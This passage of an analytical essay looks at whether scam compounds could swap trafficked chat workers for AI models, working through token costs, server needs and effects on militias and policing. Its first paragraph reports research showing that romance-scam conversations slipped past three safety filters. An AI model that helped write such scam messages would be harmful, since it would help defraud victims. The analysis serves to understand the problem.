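Scammers may not need protected computing to use AI. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, and the filters flagged none of them. Each message looks like ordinary friendliness. A scam group can therefore use a commercial model with less risk of losing its account than a ransomware group that asks for help breaking into a hospital.

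### Whether automated scams would still need havens

Paid access to a model is probably now cheaper than trafficked labour, although insiders told the interviewers that it still cost more. If a worker sends 500 messages a day and the model processes 5,000 tokens of earlier conversation before each one, that comes to 2.5 million tokens a day. At the overall prices that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded in its hacking tests, this would cost about $64 a month with Claude Opus 4.5, $35 with GLM-5.2 and less than $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The real figures could be several times higher because chat uses a different mix of text. By comparison, compounds at Shwe Kokko offered wages of roughly $1,000 a month.

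The servers would take up very little room. If each message were 50 tokens long, the 870 chat workers in a compound of 1,000 would write about 22 million tokens a day, an eighth of what one server can produce. The model would take longer to read the conversations than to write the replies, so the group might need two or three servers. It could rent them in any country or pay for a commercial service.

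If AI replaced all the chat workers, about 130 people would remain. They would no longer need a walled site, armed guards or a militia willing to hold thousands of captives. They could work from several ordinary buildings, as the groups in Vietnamese and Sri Lankan hotels tried to do, and far fewer workers would escape and tell the police about them. The border militias would lose most of the demand for what they now sell.

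The organisers of an automated scam group would still need protection from arrest, and a bank, exchange or casino that would handle the proceeds without checking their source. The chat workers never provided either of these. The group's needs would be much like those of a ransomware group, so it might prefer a government that refused extradition, or a capital city with corruptible officials and banks, to a compound on a remote border. Chen Zhi's arrest suggests that this kind of shelter can also fail, and that the people at the top have the most to lose when it does.

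There is little sign yet that AI is replacing workers in the compounds. Amnesty International's count of compounds operating in Cambodia rose in the year to April 2026, although all 34 insiders had been using ChatGPT by 2025. At the average income estimated earlier, each worker brings in about $11,000 a month, so saving $1,000 in wages is a weak reason to replace one who is making money. A group might instead keep its workers and use AI to help each of them handle more victims. Raids are a stronger reason to automate, because captives are hard to hide and slow to move. The crackdowns in Myanmar and Cambodia may therefore push groups towards AI faster than falling prices do.
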